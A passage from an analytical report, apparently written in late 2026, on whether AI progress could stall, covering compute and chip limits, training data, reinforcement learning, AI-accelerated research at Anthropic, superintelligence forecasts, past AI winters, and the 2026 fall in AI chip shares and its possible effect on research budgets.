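Physical automation could make AI's measured effect look smaller, because the comparison group is largely people in physical jobs. If robots eliminated a tenth of young people's jobs in the Stanford study's less exposed occupations, employment there would be 1% below its 2022 level instead of 10% above it. The gap between exposed and less exposed jobs would then shrink from 19% to 10%, even though machines would be doing more of the economy's work.

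## Whether the methods could stop improving

Developers improve models with more computing power, more data and better training methods. Progress could stall if one of these ran short and the others couldn't make up for it. That had not happened by late 2026, and models were improving faster than before at tasks that software can check. Much of the remaining work in mines, factories and freight yards is harder to check, so robots could stop improving even if models kept getting better at tasks like proving theorems.

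### Computing power, chips and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2020. In 2024 it concluded that this pace could continue until about 2030. By then a single run could use 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Epoch AI expected electricity and chips to be the tightest limits.

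The number of chips a run needs is

chips = operations / (speed of each chip × length of the run).

NVIDIA's H100, a standard AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 58 million H100s would take 100 days to complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Ege Erdil estimated in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that all NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had a combined speed of 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, equal to about four million H100s. The run would therefore need about 14 times the computing power of those chips.

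Epoch AI estimates that chip supply has grown about 2.3 times a year, more slowly than training runs. If the largest run grows twice as fast as the supply, its share of the world's chips doubles every year, so a run that uses 5% of them today would need them all in a little over four years. Longer runs and faster calculation methods can postpone that point. Chip makers also made room for AI by switching production from other customers, which they can do only once. For this reason, a commenter on Erdil's essay expects the rapid growth to end between 2027 and 2033.

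Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected in 2025 that the largest training run would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. The United States generates roughly 500 gigawatts on average, so it could supply even the higher figure. The difficulty is getting enough turbines, transformers and grid connections to a site in time, which developers can ease by splitting a run across several sites.

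Reaching these limits would slow the growth of computing power but not end it, because chips would keep improving. If spending stopped rising and chips did 40% more work per dollar each year, an increase that now takes one year would take about four and a half years.

### Text and reinforcement learning tasks

The supply of human writing grows much more slowly than AI developers' demand for it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that developers would exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. Developers can train on the same text several times, add images and video, or have models write new material. Model-written text works best where a program can discard the errors, as it can with code and mathematics. Robot developers have far less data, but they can collect more by recording people and machines at work.

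Reinforcement learning needs tasks and graders instead of text. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how Mechanize, a company Erdil co-founded, makes them. An engineer finds something a leading model does badly and spends a week building a task to correct it. At that rate, 1,000 engineers would produce about 50,000 tasks a year. Models can help write them, but someone still has to make sure the grader rewards good work.

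Reinforcement learning also uses computing power inefficiently, as Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 2025. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens before a grader marks the whole attempt as a pass or a failure. That result provides at most one bit of information, the amount in a coin toss, and averages only 0.08 bits if the model passes 1% of the time. Ord estimated that developers would need about a million times more computing power for reinforcement learning to match the gain from one past generation of GPT models. If that computing power grew fivefold a year, the increase would take almost nine years.

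But bits don't measure how useful the information is. When a model solves a problem that nobody has solved before, the passing grade can teach it something that no existing text contains. Ord's calculation is a good reason to expect rising costs, but models have improved much more since he published it than his estimate suggests.

Developers could also expand reinforcement learning quickly because it started as a small share of their computing budgets. Suppose it starts at 1% of the budget and grows tenfold every four months, while the whole budget grows 4.5-fold a year. After eight months it takes up more than a third of the budget, and from then on it can't grow much faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. It discusses the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The older estimate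 was that this length grew 3.3-fold a year, and the newer estimate is tenfold.

### Research effort and automated research

Laboratories can hire more researchers, but training people takes years. AI can increase research effort much faster. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code as they did before coding agents, according to The Decoder, and Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, 130 employees estimated how much Claude Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median estimate was fourfold.

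Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculates that eight times as much code implies more than twice as much research per person, if each line is worth as much as before. But The Decoder reports that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human-written code in late 2025.

METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, they were improving 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It saw no obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within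 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

Outsiders can't fully check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models Anthropic has not released.

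Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the gain came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training runs, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses the formula

speed of progress = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, including AI's, and *C* is computing power for experiments. To double the speed with labour alone, a company needs 3.5 times as much labour. If it also doubles *C*, it needs only twice as much. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand both, which would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

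Automated research could prevent a stall by finding better methods when chips or data run short. Whether it does depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Tadepalli's formula allows unlimited gains from labour alone. If the elasticity of substitution is instead 0.5, as in the earlier GDP calculations, the speed is 1/(0.55/*L* + 0.45/*C*) and cannot exceed 2.2 times the original unless *C* grows.

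| Research labour, with *C* unchanged | Speed under Tadepalli's formula | Speed with an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 times | 12.6 times | 2.2 times |

The measured acceleration doesn't show which formula is more accurate. In October, Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, that gain would produce almost exactly the doubling that METR found. But METR considered those informal answers very weak evidence, and if the true gain were about fourfold, Tadepalli's formula would fit the doubling equally well. An acceleration far above twofold at a company that had not expanded its experiments would be stronger evidence.

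### Arguments that progress will stall

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sees "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" (Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*). But he calls this a minority scenario and expects progress to continue. Others think current methods lack something essential.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. The child has therefore received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. A person would need many thousands of years to read that text.

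LeCun's alternative is a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. His version predicts a compressed description of the next scene and leaves out details such as the movement of every leaf. To plan, the program tries many actions in the model and picks those whose predicted result is closest to the goal. In 2025, Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new laboratories 65% to 80% of the time.

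That result supports LeCun's view that video can replace much of the robot data, but it doesn't show that today's methods will stall. Vision-language-action models perform similar tasks about as well, and developers can combine the approaches, as in π0.7, which uses a generated picture of the next few seconds to guide its movements.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, emphasises continual learning. A new mechanic spends months learning how a mine's machines work, and this changes her brain. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after its release. The model can keep notes and reread them, but Byrnes argues that notes can't replace the new concepts that people form as they learn. If he is right, models will struggle most in jobs where the important knowledge is local and unwritten, as it is in much of the maintenance in mines and factories.

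In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems in AI, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He expects researchers to solve them soon. Companies can retrain a model regularly on records of its work, which gives some of the benefit of continual learning without a new method. But a model retrained this way learns more slowly than a person does.

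Erdil bases his case for slow progress on revenue. He estimates that people who could work remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and treats that as the revenue AI would bring in if it did all their work. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its past percentage rate, it would reach this level in seven to eight years. But very fast growth usually slows, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly. Erdil therefore gave a median estimate of 20 years for automating all remote work, and a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less.

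He also compares AI chips with brains. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, eight billion brains do 2,000 times as many as NVIDIA's chips did at the end of 2024. If the chips' total computing power grew 2.3 times a year, they would catch up in about nine years, but he expects growth to slow here too.

Revenue has not slowed as Erdil expected. He estimated the whole AI industry's revenue in early 2025 at the low tens of billions of dollars a year. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #190*, Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $67 billion at an annual rate. That is still 0.3% of $20 trillion and would have to double eight more times to reach it, so Erdil could still be right about the date if growth slows later. However, his forecast is about the economic use of AI, and companies could take decades to adopt models that stopped needing improvement much earlier.

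### Whether a new method would arrive in time

Even if language models do stall, a better method might replace them within a few years. Scott Alexander makes this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* more. In the version that matches his figures, the chance that the next breakthrough arrives within *t* years is

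chance = *t*/(*a* + *t*).

Language models and the transformer are nine years old in his account. The formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Modern deep learning is 16 years old, so an advance of that size has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years and a 50% chance within 16.

Alexander thinks a new method would also spread faster than the transformer did. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because developers had to build larger systems, but the data centres now exist. He expects laboratories to try ideas they already have as soon as present methods falter, and progress to resume after a few months of confusion.

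His own list of landmarks gives a reason for doubt, because it has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010, a gap of 43 years. Lindy's law also estimates only the time until a breakthrough, and the breakthrough might not supply the missing ability. A world model that predicted falling boxes perfectly would not necessarily learn a mine's maintenance routines. Still, there are now far more researchers and computers than in the 1970s, so another gap of decades seems unlikely unless their funding disappears.

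### From proofs to physical work

The strongest evidence against a stall comes from mathematics and computer science. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026. In October its models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed both results.

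These advances required finding new ideas, so it is no longer plausible that models only recombine what people have written. But proofs suit reinforcement learning unusually well, because software can grade every attempt. METR cautions that the acceleration it found at Anthropic might likewise apply only to well-specified tasks that software can grade (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

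Models have also improved at work that people have to judge, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Robots are improving too, as the gains between Google's July and November models show. Performance in both areas is still below the level reached in mathematics, but these gains make it less likely that progress is confined to tasks with an automatic grader.

Physical work also varies in how easy it is to check. A camera can show whether a parcel is in the right bin, so a warehouse can grade millions of attempts without people. A badly tightened hose, however, may hold for three months before it bursts. Models can train on sorting parcels much as they train on a computer game, but to learn to tighten hoses they need either a good early measure of quality or a lot of time.

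Rare failures are expensive to measure even when each one is obvious. Suppose engineers want to know whether a new version of a robot has raised its success rate from *p*₁ = 99% to *p*₂ = 99.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the number of attempts they need with each version is about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

or 4,700. A robot that packs a box every minute would need 78 hours per version, and 100 robots would need 47 minutes. If the task is an hour-long repair, the same 100 robots would need two days, plus the time to break the machine again after each attempt. Companies with large fleets can therefore buy their way past much of this obstacle in packing, but less easily in repair.

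### Whether automated research would improve only what it can measure

Automated researchers would face the same obstacle. Reed argues that they would quickly improve benchmark scores without producing AI that is good at everything. He calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Reed first argues that models write software well partly because code itself is text, and the internet is full of it. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but few records of someone doing the work. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Algorithms that learn more from each example would not help where there are no examples.

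He thinks simulation would not fill the gap because researchers need to know what success looks like before they can simulate it. Even in software, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. In markets, information about what succeeds doesn't exist until customers choose. He responds similarly to Byrnes's argument about a missing ability, saying that automated researchers would need a wide range of real problems to test on in order to develop a good method of continual learning.

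Reed's argument applies well to the physical sectors. For example, no data centre holds a record of how the mechanics at a particular mine diagnose a strange noise. The argument is weaker where companies can measure real results and send them back, as Ambi Robotics does with its parcel-sorting robots. Automated researchers could also design methods that need fewer real trials, and simulations that predict those trials better. They can check a prediction about friction against existing recordings.

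Automated research would probably speed up robotics, but by less than it speeds up mathematics until many more robots are at work. Reed expects wide deployment in the economy to lead eventually to superintelligence. If he is right, it would be normal for AI to keep improving at office work for a time while its physical skill lags, and the lag would not mean that the methods had failed.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that abilities that matter to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once models solve nearly every problem in a test, their scores level off even if the models keep improving, so a flat score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that progress has stalled.

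### Forecasts of superintelligence

Forecasters' dates differ partly because they use different milestones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Hassabis uses "AGI" for AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether AI that knew only the physics of 1911 could discover general relativity (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*).

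The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) about a milestone in which AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
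| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Legg, September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
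| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Legg's figure comes from CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He provisionally raised it to 65% in November. Mowshowitz gives his own figure in *Quickly, There's No Time* and adds that he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher appeared by the end of 2028.

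The panel's milestone is demanding because a single difficult occupation could delay it for years. The panel also answered before METR's report and the autumn's mathematical results. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months is a short record, but these errors are a reason to give the panel's late dates less weight.

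The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts sharply. In April 2025 it treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding. By December it did not expect superintelligence until 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by early 2026 its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland then moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's report.

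Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extrapolating employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028, while extrapolating the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic gives late 2027. The February 2027 date comes from keeping only the runs of the group's model in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Nearly all the methods use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent. Remaining research that would take three years at the old rate would take 2.3 years at 1.3 times that rate and one year at three times that rate. METR considered both speeds plausible.

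None of these milestones requires robots. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, expects broadly superhuman AI by the end of 2027 but expects physical jobs to last longer because companies will need time to build and deploy enough robots, according to People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*. Even if the earliest of these forecasts is right, there would therefore be a period when AI could do nearly all office work but people still did most of the work in mines, factories and freight.

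## Past AI winters and the AI investment of 2026

Progress can also stop because people stop paying for it. AI funding collapsed for machine translation after 1966, for much of academic AI from 1973, and for expert systems from 1987. Each time, sponsors withdrew after the technology had disappointed them. In late 2026, by contrast, investors were selling AI shares while the models were improving faster than before.

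### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated 49 selected Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words. The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation then funded about a decade of research. At the agencies' request, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge the results. According to ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), the goal of the research was to turn foreign technical writing into English as good as an American scientist's.

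The committee printed four systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology. One system translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". In a test with physics texts, people who read raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension. When the Georgetown project had people correct machine output in 1962, the process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

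The government had little need for translation machines anyway. The employment service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

The ALPAC report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for some twenty years, according to Hutchins (1996). ALPAC put the government's total spending at $20 million, but Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more accurate, because much of the rest probably paid for computer equipment. A few projects survived into the 1970s, while others, including Georgetown's, had lost their funding before the report appeared. The committee wanted research on language to continue, and its chairman recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, more than the agencies had been spending on average. But the report convinced the public and most scientists outside the field that machine translation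 was hopeless.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain, one research council was the main funder of university science. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council's head asked James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, for a review to help it decide which AI projects to support. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his review as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion.

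Lighthill's 1973 report concluded that AI had failed to achieve its "grandiose objectives". One of these was a general-purpose robot, and his side called it a mirage in a televised debate that year. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search. If a robot can choose between ten actions at each step, a three-step plan has 1,000 possible sequences, but a 12-step plan has a trillion. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need almost 12 days to try them all. Programs that worked on toy problems therefore failed on real ones. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, replied that AI researchers had known about this problem from the beginning.

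After the report, AI research continued at only a few British universities. The government resumed large-scale funding in 1983, when it started a £350 million computing programme in response to a similar one in Japan.

American researchers lost funding at about the same time. In 1974 the Defense Department's research agency cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University because the system understood words only in a particular order. A 1969 law requiring the agency to favour research with a direct military purpose also contributed to the cuts.

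The cuts mainly hurt the largest laboratories. The historian Thomas Haigh argues that the wider field had no winter in the 1970s, since membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

In the 1980s, companies became major sponsors of AI. They hoped expert systems would let ordinary employees make decisions as good as a specialist's. An expert system stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate program combined the rules to reach a conclusion. For example, a rule might add a second cabinet to a computer order if the disk drives didn't fit in the first. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to configure its minicomputers, and by one estimate saved $40 million in six years.

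Companies were investing about $1 billion a year in expert systems by 1985, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares that boom with the current one. The US and Japanese governments also funded large research programmes.

Expert systems gave unreliable answers to cases their rules didn't quite cover. They couldn't learn, so specialists had to write new rules whenever products or procedures changed. Senator adds that the systems often did only a small part of a professional's job. Software that diagnosed illnesses, for instance, saved doctors little time because diagnosis took up little of their day.

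The hardware market collapsed first. Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, computers built for the programming language Lisp. By 1987, cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same software, and an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared within about a year. In 1988 the US government's Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI. Most of the Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s. Senator dates the end of this winter to the mid-1990s, though others extend it to 2000.

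Lisp machines were specialised computers that failed because cheaper competition made them unprofitable, not because the software got worse. Today's makers of AI chips face the same risk.

### What the winters had in common

In all three cases, early successes came from narrow problems, such as translating 49 chosen sentences or configuring one company's minicomputers, and the methods didn't extend to harder ones. Most of the money was a bet on future results. Customers also had cheaper alternatives, at least to machine translation and Lisp machines. Before 1980, AI had very few sponsors, so a report to one council or three agencies could end much of the funding.

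Senator finds a similar pattern of enthusiasm today, on a much larger scale. Judging by paper titles, the main American AI conference had eight papers on expert systems in 1980 and 264 on large language models in 2025. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024. Adjusted for inflation, with prices roughly tripling between 1985 and 2024, that is more than 80 times what companies invested in expert systems at the height of that boom, though the 2024 figure covers all kinds of AI.

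He suggests that a boom can end in disillusionment, realism or what he calls explosion. The expert systems boom ended in disillusionment, when investors gave up on the technology. With realism, the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. In an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. But internet shares crashed in 2000, long before the internet reached most of its present users, so a technology can succeed even if many early investors lose money.

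The comparison with expert systems is weakest on usefulness and progress. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Senator cites an earlier finding from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Anthropic's figures include only the customers who stayed or joined, but such growth would be unlikely if the technology failed in 95% of companies.

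Far more people also use language models than ever used an expert system. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025, most of them on the free version, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT* (2025). Expert systems also couldn't learn, whereas developers keep finding ways to train better language models. An AI winter that began now would therefore need a different cause, such as spending growing faster than revenue.

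### Spending and debt

Sales of AI chips are a good indicator of companies' spending on data centres. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). That is an annual rate of about $430 billion, excluding buildings, electricity and other suppliers' equipment.

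Technology companies used to pay for most of their data centres from profits, but they now borrow heavily too. The hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank of England put their total AI-related exposure at more than $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Some of this exposure does not appear as debt in their accounts. For example, SpaceX arranged a $32 billion debt deal in November to pay for access to chips, which Bloomberg describes as one of several deals designed to protect technology companies' credit ratings.

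In its November report on financial stability, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread. For example, a chipmaker might guarantee a loan to a data-centre company, which uses the money to buy the chipmaker's products and rents them to an AI laboratory. If the laboratory can't pay its rent, the data-centre company may default. The chipmaker then has to repay the lender and loses a customer. Nvidia has given such support to other companies in the supply chain.

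The Bank also reported that some private lenders were becoming more selective about AI projects. In July, it had estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could cut UK GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). By November, spillovers to other markets were still limited.

### Revenue at the leading laboratories

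Whether the laboratories can pay for this computing power depends on how fast their revenue grows. The table's figures for Anthropic come from Financial Express, and those for OpenAI come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The fundraising plans come from Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
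|---|---|---|
| Revenue at an annual rate | $50 billion (November) | $68 billion (third quarter) |
| Latest growth | About zero in two months | 47% in one quarter |
| Spending commitments, mainly for computing | About $750 billion by the end of the decade | About $895 billion |
| Commitments divided by annual revenue | 15 | 13 |
| Latest fundraising | Seeking $20 billion, after first planning $30 billion or more | $81 billion from selling shares to the public |

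The two companies calculate annualised revenue differently, according to AFP's *Anthropic says revenue jumped to nearly $17B last quarter* (2026). The figure for Anthropic here is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below its internal target, largely because customers were less impressed by GPT-6.2 than by the original GPT-6. If its commitments were spread evenly over four years, they would cost about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its present revenue. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. That money plus a year's revenue would not cover one year of these payments, even if the company had no other expenses. The payments probably start lower and rise later, which gives the company more time but requires more growth.

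Anthropic is closer to covering its costs with revenue. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, or 3% of revenue, after an operating profit in the second. Its net loss was $23.29 billion, but changes in the accounting value of financial instruments caused most of the net losses over the first nine months of the year. Even so, Anthropic can meet its commitments only if its revenue keeps growing rapidly or investors keep supplying money.

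### The fall in AI shares

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, is the clearest measure of the fall. The table combines closing levels from EconoTimes, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) and *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026).

| Date | Index at close | Change from record |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 7,083 | |
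| 22 June 2026 | 14,635 | Record |
| End of September 2026 | 12,629 | −14% |
| 30 October 2026 | 10,689 | −27% |
| 20 November 2026 | 8,409 | −42.5% |
| 4 December 2026 | 9,362 | −36% |

The index fell by more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that it had lost that much two months in a row. But it had more than doubled in the first half of the year, so in early December it was still 32% above its level at the start of 2026. Major share indices had fallen by only about 4–6% in three months, according to Reuters.

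In early July, some investors sold to take profits or because they worried about conflict in the Middle East, according to *The year's hottest rally is losing steam* (Towfighi, 2026). Later that month, a breakthrough by the Chinese developer Moonshot added to fears of competition and excess capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Stocks Fall to Bear-Market Brink in AI Unwind*. Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com, attributed the autumn losses to fear that AI would bring in less money than investors had hoped and that companies would therefore invest less.

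Investment can slump while AI capabilities keep improving. The chip index fell 25% in October and November. During those two months, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, Google released a better robot control model, and METR reported faster progress at Anthropic.

Although share prices had fallen, investment in AI had not yet slumped. Nvidia expected its quarterly revenue to rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion. Anthropic's share sale was the largest ever, and although its shares briefly fell below their initial price, they were 45% above it by early December. However, orders can lag behind share prices because companies often sign contracts for chips and buildings long before delivery.

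### How often steep rises end in crashes

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), economists Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You studied earlier booms in US industries from 1926 to 2014. The title refers to Eugene Fama, an economist who doubts that anyone can reliably identify a bubble before it bursts. They looked for cases in which an industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points.

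In 21 of the 40 such cases, the shares then fell by at least 40% within two years, which is the study's definition of a crash. Average returns after the steep rises were not unusually low, because gains in some industries made up for crashes in others. Crashes were more likely after larger rises, with a probability of about 80% when an industry had beaten the market by 150 percentage points.

The 53% crash rate is based on only 40 cases. If the cases were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 68%. The true uncertainty is greater because several industries often boomed together, as in the late 1990s.

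By June 2026, the rise in chip shares was almost certainly steep enough to meet the study's definition. By 20 November the shares had fallen more than 40% on daily prices. The study used monthly data, however, and at the end of November the index was 35.5% below its record. A crash after such a steep rise is fairly ordinary, so it needs no special explanation. The study measured share prices, so its results can't show whether AI products will keep improving or research funding will fall.

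### How a slump could slow research

Serving existing customers brings in money immediately, while training a better model costs money long before it earns any. A laboratory's research budget is roughly

research budget = revenue − cost of serving customers and other operations + outside money.

Suppose a laboratory has $50 billion in revenue, spends $35 billion on operations and raises $45 billion from investors. It can spend $60 billion on research, including training. If investors provide only $15 billion the next year, while revenue and operating costs stay the same, the research budget halves to $30 billion.

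Laboratories also depend on outside money indirectly, because they rent many of their computers from companies that borrow to build data centres. If lenders withdraw, a laboratory can't expand even if its own finances are sound. Anthropic could probably keep research near its present level without new investors, but it would struggle to pay for its planned growth in computing power.

The two formulas used earlier for automated research give a rough idea of the effect on progress when computing power for experiments falls.

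| Change from today | Speed under Tadepalli's formula | Speed with an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the computing power, same labour | 73% | 69% |
| Half the computing power, twice the labour | 107% | 85% |
| One-tenth of the computing power, same labour | 35% | 20% |

Under either formula, halving the computing power for experiments would slow research by about 30%, which is far from a stall. If AI also doubled the effective amount of research labour, that would offset most or all of the loss. A slump could cause a near-stall only if it removed most of the computing power. These estimates may be too optimistic, because AI systems doing research would also use the laboratory's computing power. The estimates also leave out the final training runs, which would shrink or stop growing if budgets fell.

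A slump would probably take a year or more to have its full effect, because data centres under construction would still open. Laboratories with long contracts could keep using the computers they had reserved, but would have to pay for them even if their revenue fell. A laboratory that ran out of cash might have to stop training. Stronger competitors could then hire its staff and rent its computers cheaply, so progress across the field could slow less than one would expect from the number of failed companies.

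These effects could also reinforce each other. If a smaller research budget led to a disappointing model, customers would spend less on it and investors would have another reason to leave. A weak release can affect revenue quickly, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.2, even while other companies' models are improving. Google DeepMind is partly protected by its parent company's other profitable businesses, but the hyperscalers' growing debts could limit how long they keep paying for research.

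Companies that automate physical work often have less revenue to keep them running if investment falls. Aurora's losses, for example, far exceed its sales. If investors stopped funding companies like Aurora, driverless trucks could spread more slowly even while language models continued to improve.

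## How far automation would continue after research stalled

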